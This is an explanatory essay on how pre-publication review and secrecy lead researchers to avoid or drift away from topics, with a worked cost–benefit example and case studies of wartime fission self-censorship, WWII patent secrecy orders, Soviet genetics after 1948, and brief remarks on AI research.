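# Topic avoidance and drift in AI research under publication review and secrecy

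## How review and secrecy can change what researchers study

Many researchers need permission before they publish. Pre-publication review is a requirement or request that someone other than the authors and the journal approve a text before it becomes public. Governments use it to protect military secrets, and companies use it to protect their products and reputations. Researchers who expect a refusal may never begin a project. These decisions are harder to detect than the blocking of a finished paper because they leave no draft or refusal as evidence.

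There is little research on these invisible losses. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, note that scholars rarely study scientific censorship empirically because it is hard to detect and measure. Lawyers have written for longer about the chilling effect, in which people hold back because they fear what might happen to them, even though no rule has stopped them. But Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, finds little systematic theory or evidence in that literature either.

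### Forms of restriction and their purposes

Classification is a government's decision to keep certain information secret from everyone except authorised people. It can cover a whole subject in advance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the US Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, so a physicist's own calculation can be secret before any official has read it. A government can also issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and suspends the patent application. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorises these orders.

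Other restrictions come from employers, contracts or the researchers themselves. Where company approval is required, staff need consent from managers or lawyers before they submit a paper. An embargo bars publication until a set date or event, such as the repair of a software flaw. Under a confidentiality agreement, a researcher gets data or access to a system in return for a promise to keep certain facts private. Secrecy can also be self-imposed. A group may decide that its results are too dangerous or too valuable to release, and occasionally a whole field holds back. The sociologist Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, gives the example of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research associated with the Asilomar conference of 1975.

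Reviewers also differ in their powers. Redaction removes specific passages or data, and the authors publish the rest. Editorial control goes beyond removing confidential facts and lets a reviewer change or block a report's conclusions or wording. Readers can often see that a report has redactions, but not that a reviewer has softened its conclusion.

There are good reasons for review. A paper on weapons or on breaking into computers may help someone who wants to do harm. A company that has spent years on a technique loses its lead if an employee publishes it. Review also catches errors and can protect the privacy of people whose records a study uses. Clark and colleagues, many of whom worry about growing censoriousness in science, accept that scientists may reasonably weigh the harm before releasing work that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. But they want measurements of that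 harm, because some evidence suggests that people overestimate research's harms and underestimate its benefits.

The conflict is acute in dangerous-capability research, which studies or measures whether an AI system could help cause severe harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Attackers may learn from detailed results, but without any results a government may be unaware of a danger. Outside evaluators do some of this work. They are organisations separate from the AI company whose models or safeguards they test, and they depend on that company for access.

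Some proposals are intended to deter certain research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues 28 mechanisms that could support an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. One would require high-risk organisations to submit results to an inspecting authority before publication, and another would require them to register their research plans. Scher expects legal prohibition to reduce effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its former level, but calls this informal estimate speculative. The prohibition is meant to make people abandon the banned research, but the concern is that they may also avoid related research that is still permitted.

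### Five responses

A researcher who faces review has several ways to respond, and they leave very different evidence behind.

| Response | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The researcher does the same study under different words, so that it attracts less attention | The paper, though a keyword search may miss it |
| Withholding | The researcher does the study but does not publish it, or publishes it late or in part | Sometimes a leaked draft or an unexplained delay |
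| Topic avoidance | The researcher does not take up a subject, or drops it, because of expected trouble with review, secrecy or controversy | Usually nothing, unless the researcher talks |
| Topic drift | The mix of subjects that a group or field studies changes over time | A change in the counts of papers, without its cause |
| Leaving | The researcher changes employer or quits the field | A new job, often without a stated reason |

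The literature on self-censorship makes these distinctions differently. Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as action to keep particular ideas from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. They count both not pursuing a controversial idea and not disseminating one as self-censorship. The two affect the public record very differently, because someone can still release a withheld result years later, whereas an avoided study has no result to release. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, whose definition Penney quotes, restricts self-censorship to voluntary withholding where no formal obstacle exists, which excludes an employee whose manager has refused permission.

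Kempner reserves "self-censorship" for silences that researchers themselves trace to a political controversy, which excludes the ordinary adjustments they make to suit funders when raising money. The term "topic avoidance" needs the same limit, so that it doesn't include, for example, a physicist who moves to biology out of curiosity.

### A worked example

The effect of review on a choice of topic can be put as a small sum. The figures are fictitious and serve only as an illustration. A researcher can spend the next year on topic A or topic B. A published paper on A is worth 10 to the researcher, counting interest, reputation and usefulness together, and a published paper on B is worth 8. Nobody reviews work on B. Work on A goes to a reviewer, which costs the researcher 0.5 in time and paperwork, and the reviewer approves 75% of papers. A blocked paper is worth nothing. Topic A then yields,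 on average,

0.75 × 10 − 0.5 = 7,

and the researcher picks B. Writing *p* for the approval rate, the two topics are equally attractive when 10*p* − 0.5 = 8, which gives *p* = 0.85. Below 85% the researcher leaves A. A colleague who values A at 13 expects 0.75 × 13 − 0.5 = 9.25 and stays.

In a laboratory of 100 such people, 80 value A at 10 and 20 value it at 13. Without review, all of them would write on A. With review, 80 switch to B and 20 submit papers on A, of which the reviewer approves 15 and blocks 5. An auditor who counts refusals finds five, but 85 papers on A are missing. If the reviewer becomes more lenient and approves 84%, refusals fall to about three, but the 80 still stay away because A now yields them 7.9. A low rejection rate therefore does not show that review has a small effect, since it covers only the papers people still submit.

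When rules are vague, a researcher has to guess *p*. Suppose the true approval rate is 90%, so that A would yield 8.5 and beat B. A researcher who guesses 80% expects 7.5 from A, chooses B, and never submits the paper that would have corrected the guess. This is close to the standard legal theory of chilling effects, which Schauer set out in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). According to Penney's summary, Schauer treats the chilled speaker as someone who weighs costs and risks. Even a person who knows that their speech is lawful must consider the risk that a court will rule wrongly and the expense of a defence.

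Delay lowers the value of A. If waiting reduces a paper's value by more than 15%, perhaps because a rival publishes first, A is worth less than B even when the reviewer approves everything. Career penalties make refusal worse than a wasted year. If a refusal carries an added penalty of 4, such as a missed promotion, the yield of A falls from 7 to 6 and the break-even approval rate rises to about 89%. A penalty above 5 makes the enthusiast avoid A too.

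The same calculation applies to relabelling. If a blander title subtracts 0.5 from the total but raises the approval rate to 95%, A yields 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, and the researcher keeps the topic and changes the words. Relabelling is likely to be common wherever reviewers judge by vocabulary.

Penney considers this view narrow and empirically weak. He argues that people in uncertain situations look for the prevailing social norm and conform to it, so a chilling effect produces socially acceptable speech as well as silence. A new employee who sees no colleague working on A may never consider it. If researchers avoid A because they weigh the likely consequences, a clearer rule and a higher approval rate should bring them back to it, but if they are conforming, relaxing the rule may change little until respected colleagues publish on A again.

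### How to measure avoidance

A direct way to study topic avoidance is to ask researchers about it. In a national survey of US faculty that Clark and colleagues cite, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Estimates of self-censorship in the same survey varied widely with the question. While 25% called themselves very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications, 91% were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. Neither figure counts abandoned projects. A survey can give more detail by asking about one subject at a time, as *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* does for a series of contested conclusions. More conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every conclusion, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.35, so the overall result of such a survey depends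 on who responds.

Interviews can recover reasons and sequences of events that a questionnaire misses, but they share its weaknesses. Kempner, who used both methods after a political controversy in 2003 over grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warns that people misremember their motives after a few years, that frightened people may decline to take part, and that angry ones may be eager to. Both methods are also likely to miss anyone who left the field before the study began or never entered it.

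American courts have run into the same difficulty. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters sued over army files on political activists. According to Askin (2009), in *chilling effect*, the Supreme Court held five to four that the plaintiffs were plainly not chilled, since they had been willing to identify themselves by suing. That reasoning makes a chill hard to prove in court, because the people best placed to prove it are those who will not come forward.

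Experiments can test how reviewers treat different topics. Clark and colleagues describe one in which ethics boards received research proposals that were identical except for the group whose treatment they would examine. The boards more often rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men than proposals to test for discrimination against women or minorities, and they cited flaws, such as small samples, that they did not object to consistently. Researchers can use this kind of audit to estimate the approval rate in the sum above for each topic, but not the number of people who never applied.

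The remaining approach is to count papers or patents and compare researchers under pressure with similar researchers who are not. Work on the secret patents of the Second World War uses this approach. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) is a recent example, though it examines political pressure on economists rather than publication review. In early 2025 the press published a list of words that US agencies were flagging in grant applications and other documents, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The three economists collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Authors post working papers before journal review, so the dates are close to when the papers were written.

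Rohner and colleagues compared papers from US universities that rely heavily on federal money with papers from US universities that rely on it less. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first, a method known as difference-in-differences, which removes whatever affected both. The share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.7 percentage points more at the dependent universities (*p* = 0.025). A plain count would have missed this, because the total number of such papers rose in 2024 and 2025 to more than 500 a year. A version that follows the gap year by year gives 2.5 points (*p* = 0.052), and one that classifies authors by their own university gives 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

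The decline also appeared among papers that acknowledge no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship rather than lost grants. It is harder to tell whether economists changed their questions or only their words. About half of the decline came from papers whose central question concerned gender, race or the environment. But the researchers identified those papers by the flagged words, so a paper that kept its question and changed its vocabulary would also have dropped out of the count. Kempner had noticed the same problem with grant databases. Once researchers remove sensitive words from their titles, a keyword search can't show whether funding for the subject has fallen. The estimate is also relative to economists at the less dependent universities, so it is too low if they held back too.

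Publication counts exclude work that companies keep internal. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes this effect in AI security, where outsiders publish attacks on deployed models but companies have little incentive to describe their defences in comparable detail. The public literature can therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if effective defences exist. Someone who counted only papers might mistake this withholding for a lack of interest in defence.

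### Other explanations for a change of topic

Research topics change for many reasons unrelated to review, and technical fashion is among the strongest. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts AI safety papers by subject and finds that the share on understanding how models function fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links this drift to the arrival of large language models and chat products, which gave researchers new things to attack and protect. Because these figures are shares, a subject's figure can fall even while the number of papers on it grows.

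In social media research, industry ties vary with the subject studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds such ties in 49% of published work in the field. They are unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The count can't show whether this is because companies fund the questions they like or because researchers with company ties avoid platform design, expecting trouble over papers on it.

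Hiring can change what a field studies even if no researcher's interests change, because a laboratory that recruits only engineers will publish different papers from one that also recruits sociologists. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that corporate AI research focuses more on work done before a product's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that arise in use, such as bias. The paper attributes this focus to the profit motive. Competition may also lead a group to drop a problem that a rival has solved, or to stop publishing so that rivals cannot copy its results.

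Review is the more likely cause when the change begins soon after a new rule, is larger among people the rule covers than among similar people it doesn't, and affects the subjects reviewers object to. Even then, the strongest evidence is usually a message, memo or draft from inside the organisation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is publishing only its favourable findings unless they have access to internal records.

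## Fission papers and secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, American nuclear physicists agreed to withhold their papers, and the US Patent Office sealed more than 11,000 patent applications. The leading physicists mostly kept working on fission inside a secret government project. Companies outside the war research programme tended to leave the fields in which the office had sealed their applications.

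### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atom, such as uranium, after a neutron strikes it. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more atoms, starting a chain reaction that can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped to England from the Nazis, began looking for such a reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. Szilard patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right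 about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

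On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if American physicists decided to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French group assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

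Experiments at Columbia gave the same result. Fermi wanted to publish, but he gave way to Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré with a friend in Joliot's group, cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would delay printing them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The journals would have a record of who had submitted first, so authors would lose less by waiting.

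The plan nearly worked. British physicists expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. On 5 April, however, Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the news agency Science Service had already told the American press about neutron experiments at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Szilard replied that those experiments concerned a harmless side effect and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he favoured publishing.

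Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason for the refusal: an American letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot's cable is better evidence, and in it he cites the press report. The group had other reasons too, which Weart reconstructs partly from its members' later recollections. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared that losing priority would cost them funding for nuclear power research. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question.

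The Columbia physicists then released their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education and the War Office. Both countries soon had official research programmes.

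### Breit's review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while American journals kept publishing on it almost as before. The US government did not intervene. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

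Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to delay publishing a paper of his own, whose calculations suggested that a nuclear reactor could work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that withholding work was harder on physicists who had not yet made their names, and he proposed a special fund to supplement their salaries.

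Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it would work in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the group, eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding it also hindered the Allies, because British reactor physicists too considered carbon an unlikely choice.

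In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on the common form of uranium, U-238. Turner predicted that neutrons would turn it into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This element was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process. Self-censorship works only if authors can recognise a dangerous result, and these two capable physicists had not seen the connection with fission.

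The protests that followed strengthened the case for an outside reviewer. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking them to submit fission papers to his group before publication. Its members circulated each paper by post, cleared those they thought harmless and restricted the others to a few researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

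This pre-publication review had no legal force, but according to Weart it covered all American fission research within a few weeks. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed it six months earlier. He changed his mind as the German army was defeating France.

Some of the papers waited more than five years for publication. On 5 March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, sent Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, 18 articles and letters that their authors had withheld during the war. In his covering letter, quoted in APS News (2024), Tate gave Condon a last chance to stop their publication. Two of the withheld letters reported the production of plutonium (element 94). The journal printed both in 1946, along with Turner's paper.

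Historians can follow this withholding almost paper by paper because so many letters survive. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) archive holds Breit and Tate's correspondence about the restrictions, including exchanges with Fermi, Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

### Flerov and the missing papers

American journals became visibly thinner. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. Censorship of fission papers can explain only part of this, since many physicists had also left their usual subjects for radar and other war work.

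In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and their report appeared in the *Physical Review*. In the usual account, Flerov, by then in military service, looked through foreign journals early in 1942 for responses. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the Americans who had led the field. He inferred that the United States had made the subject secret because it was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence had already obtained reports on British bomb research, so it is unclear how much his letter contributed to the revival of Soviet work later that year.

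A count of published papers would have shown a sudden drift away from fission. Flerov knew how promising the subject was and noticed that its best-known authors had disappeared from the journals at the same time, so he recognised that work was being withheld. Breit's committee had kept the contents of individual papers secret, but by stopping nearly all of them it had revealed that the subject mattered.

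### Physicists inside the secret project

The leading American fission researchers kept working on the subject. After the French refusal, Szilard and Fermi turned to producing a chain reaction, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Szilard was chief physicist at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1946. He helped build the first reactor that sustained a chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Fermi, also at Chicago, led the work on the reactor. For these men, secrecy brought a larger budget and many more colleagues. Their careers are a poor guide to those of less prominent physicists, some of whom may have dropped nuclear research because they had no place in the project.

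After the war, Congress wrote secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act defined a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Research on civilian reactors was therefore secret by default, along with weapons design. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. Since it gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, anyone who wanted to work on reactors needed a place in the official programme or a contract with it.

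### Secrecy orders on patents

The government had been sealing inventions in other fields since 1940, when a law of 1 July allowed the Patent Office to issue secrecy orders if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four agencies. A recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it. Inventors had no right of appeal, and from 1941 disclosure could bring two years in prison and a fine of $10,000. They could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if they eventually received a patent.

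*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), provides the main evidence on the consequences. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. Gross identified 8,475 of these applications in the archives of three agencies and matched 6,353 to patents granted by 1979. The rest had been abandoned or were still secret. Two of them, on cryptography, did not become patents until 2000.

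The patent office sealed far more applications in some fields than in others. Among patents filed between 1939 and 1945 and eventually granted, it had sealed 75% in nuclear reactions, 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. Gross leaves the bomb project's patents out of his main analysis because they stayed sealed when the rest were released.

On 30 August 1945 the Patent Office announced that it would rescind nearly all outstanding secrecy orders together on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy. Much of the study's value comes from this release, because it lets researchers examine what firms did after the restriction ended.

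### Which firms left the restricted fields

Gross compared patent owners that were heavily affected by secrecy orders with owners that were lightly affected, before and after the war. He included only owners, mostly firms, that had at least one pre-war patent in a broad field and at least one wartime secrecy order in the same field, which gave 727 pairings of an owner and a field. He did not use firms without secrecy orders as the comparison group because the two kinds of firm differ in other ways, as a firm that invents radar equipment differs from one that invents cigar boxes.

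Let *s* be the share of an owner's applications in a field from 1940 to 1945 that the government made secret. Gross estimated, for each five-year period *t*,

probability of any patent in the field = owner-and-field effect + period effect + β<sub>*t*</sub> × *s*.

This is another difference-in-differences estimate. The first two terms remove permanent differences between owners and fields, and changes common to all of them. The coefficient β<sub>*t*</sub> measures how much more the probability changed relative to 1930–34 for an owner with every application sealed than for one with none sealed. The estimates below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

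| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 (9.0) | −30.4 (8.7) | −24.5 (8.5) |
| Without a war research contract | −39.6 (10.9) | −38.2 (10.4) | −25.5 (10.6) |
| With a war research contract | +11.9 (17.0) | +8.8 (18.7) | +2.6 (18.0) |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 (15.1) | −64.6 (14.5) | −40.1 (15.5) |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −21.7 (13.6) | −18.1 (14.2) | −17.9 (13.4) |

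The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 45 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size. By this formula, an owner with half its applications sealed would be about 13 points less likely to patent in the field again. But when Gross grouped owners by the share of their applications that were sealed, most of the effect came from those with more than three-quarters sealed. Their probability of patenting in the field again fell by 24 to 30 points over the three periods. For owners with between a quarter and three-quarters sealed, it fell by 9 or 10 points, and the evidence for that effect was statistically weak.

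The full sample shows no sign that the heavily affected owners were already leaving the field before the war. If they had been, the orders would not explain their departure. Between 1930–34 and 1935–39, their probability of patenting in the field rose by 17 percentage points more than that of the other owners (standard error 11). Among small owners, however, the corresponding estimate is −27 points (standard error 18), so some of the post-war fall in that group may continue an earlier decline.

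Gross describes the pattern as a shift away from the restricted fields, but part of it was owners giving up patenting altogether. Among 476 owners, the heavily affected ones were again less likely to patent in any field, by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and 36 in 1951–55. By 1956–60 the gap was 21 points and only marginally significant. It was much wider, between 61 and 85 points, among owners who had patented in only one field before the war and so had no other speciality to fall back on, though there were only 87 of them.

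Both sets of estimates measure departures, but not where a firm that left radar went next, and they don't count firms that changed subject within a broad field. It is also unclear why firms stayed away after the orders ended. Gross suggests that returning to an old line of research was expensive, since a firm might have to rebuild its staff and know-how, and that the peacetime secrecy law of 1951 may have prolonged the risk of new orders.

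### Effects on later inventions and sales

Gross counted later patents that cite the sealed ones to see whether secrecy also held back other inventors. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would therefore be misleading, so Gross used differences in how long patents stayed secret. An inventor who applied in 1940 usually waited until late 1945 for release, while one who applied in 1945 waited only months. If secrecy itself reduced citations, secret patents from early in the war should have fewer citations, relative to open patents in the same class and year, than secret patents from its end.

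Among firms without war research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely than one from 1940 to receive any citation by 1979, after this adjustment (standard error 4.4). Of all such patents, 86% received at least one. Gross also reports that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations as the 1940 patents, though his appendix table gives 1.77. The difference is clearest between receiving no citations and receiving one or two, and he found no reliable effect on the chance of receiving four or more.

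Several checks support a causal reading. About 13,000 patents went through the same secrecy evaluation without receiving an order, and they show no comparable pattern. Firms could still build on their own sealed inventions, so secrecy should not have affected how often they cited their own patents, and it had no detectable effect. The result also holds when Gross compares patents within the same firm and when he leaves out weapons. The data still have a serious gap, because patents did not list citations until February 1947. Gross therefore also tracked technical words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, and again the words from longer-sealed patents spread less.

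The damage to later invention was temporary. Patents filed three or four years later were less likely to cite patents that had been kept secret longer, but this difference had disappeared among patents filed ten or more years later. Gross concludes that secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the secret ideas were not forgotten.

His evidence on sales comes from a single company, Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. He searched its product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patent titles, 45 of them from secret patents. The 1944 catalogue included none of the secret terms and 50 of the other 527. The 1946 catalogue included one secret term and 59 of the others, and by 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with a block on commercial use during the war. But most of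 the terms came from other companies' patents, and only 13 came from Du Pont's own secret patents. The catalogues can't show whether Du Pont kept its own products off the market or could not buy and license those of other companies.

### Whether the orders kept inventions secret

By Gross's measure, the secrecy orders largely kept the inventions out of print. Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms in books or in the text of open patents. They became much more common after the secret patents were released, while terms from patents that had been evaluated but not placed under an order showed no such jump. Other wartime security rules also limited what people could print, so the orders were not solely responsible. The test covers only publication, so it can't detect theft by spies, who would have had no reason to publish the terms.

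The restricted subjects did not shrink overall. Gross ranked patent classes by the share of applications that the office had sealed and compared the top quarter with classes that had no secrecy orders. The most restricted classes grew faster before, during and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948 that may simply reflect demobilisation. Some firms left these fields, while others entered or expanded in them. Because the two groups were already growing at different rates before the war, the comparison can't show whether the restricted classes would have grown even faster without the orders.

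### What patents cannot show

A firm that stops patenting may still be doing research but relying on trade secrets, and it would look the same in Gross's data as a firm that had abandoned the subject. In August 1945, several US officials worried that a peacetime version of the policy would lead inventors to keep their work secret. Gross thinks many of the affected firms did change their research. He argues that if they had changed only how they protected their inventions, large firms should have responded more strongly than small ones, but the opposite happened. This argument is indirect, since he has no records of research budgets or laboratory projects.

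Patent data also omit work that would never have been patented. Universities filed few applications in this period, so the data include little academic science. If an engineer proposed a radar project in 1946 and a manager rejected it as not worth the risk, the data would not show it.

### Insiders and outsiders

In the patent data, the comparison between war contractors and others comes closest to the fission physicists' situation. The contracts came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main agency for wartime research. A contractor whose invention was under a secrecy order still had a customer for the work and could ask permission to show it to military suppliers. A firm outside the programme could do little with such an invention except use it internally. Contractors received around 60–80% of the secrecy orders, yet Gross found no detectable retreat from their fields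 and no loss of later citations.

The two groups in the table differ by about 52 points for 1946–50 and 47 for 1951–55. If the estimates for the two groups are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. For 1956–60 the difference is 28 points with a similar standard error, so it is unclear whether the groups still differed. The data on contractors are too imprecise to show whether they and outsiders differed in how likely they were to give up patenting altogether, even in the first years after the war.

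Contractors were also unusual companies. They included Bell Labs, General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont, which had large research staffs and many fields to work in. Gross reports the results by size and by contract separately, so some of the protection that seems to come from being inside the programme may come from company size instead. The evidence from the physicists has a similar problem, because the project recruited people who were already leaders in fission.

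Breit himself left fission research for other military work. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, chose him to supervise early work on the bomb, but according to the Nuclear Museum he resigned the next year, frustrated by the lack of progress and by breaches of security. His job eventually went to Robert Oppenheimer. Breit moved to the proximity fuze, a device that detonates a shell when it comes near its target, and later to ballistics.

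## Soviet genetics after the ban of 1948

In August 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist. The ban weakened after Stalin's death in 1953 and ended in the mid-1960s. Some geneticists continued their work by describing it as something else, and a few found protection in the nuclear programme. Many others lost their posts, and unlike the American fission physicists, most of them had no secret project to join.

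### Lysenko's claims and the August session

Lysenko became known in the late 1920s for vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter cereals so that farmers can sow them in spring. The technique was older than Lysenko and sometimes made crops ripen sooner. He claimed that it would greatly increase yields and that treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring. He and the ideologist Isai Prezent turned these ideas into a doctrine named after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died. According to this doctrine, breeders could "retrain" a plant's heredity by changing its surroundings.

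*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that geneticists promised new crop varieties within four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. His promises appealed to a government facing repeated crop failures. When his methods failed, he blamed enemies, and during Stalin's purges such accusations could be fatal. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. In 1940 they arrested its first president, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, universities went on teaching genetics, and biologists criticised Lysenko openly until 1948.

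The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, before about 700 people. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's opening speech, which dismissed the idea of a hereditary substance as reactionary. Only eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics or asked for free discussion. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so disagreeing with him meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later, but Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, refused.

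### How the state enforced the ban

On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine or failed to teach in its spirit. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow State University, which lost the entire staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks. Research collections were also damaged, including mutant strains that geneticists would have needed to resume their experiments.

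The most careful figures come from the geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues report that he counted 127 teachers, including 66 professors, who lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He put the total affected after the session at several thousand, including people who were demoted or removed from leadership positions rather than dismissed.

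The research institutes of the Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities. The Academy's president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother. He publicly accepted Lysenko's ideas and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology, and in return the authorities let him carry out the purge internally. He called the affair sad and shameful in his diary.

Paper reviewers have nothing like the power that Soviet officials had over geneticists. Many geneticists had colleagues who had died in prison or been executed by firing squad. Iurii Polianskii, a zoologist who lost his post at Leningrad State University, recalled in 1987 that people feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends. Reviewers of fission papers also had a different purpose. They wanted to keep dangerous results from an enemy, whereas Soviet officials wanted to impose a doctrine, and foreign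 journals openly published the science those officials were suppressing. The case can therefore show how researchers behave when a subject becomes dangerous to their careers, but it provides little evidence about the harms and benefits of keeping hazardous knowledge secret.

### Belyaev's foxes

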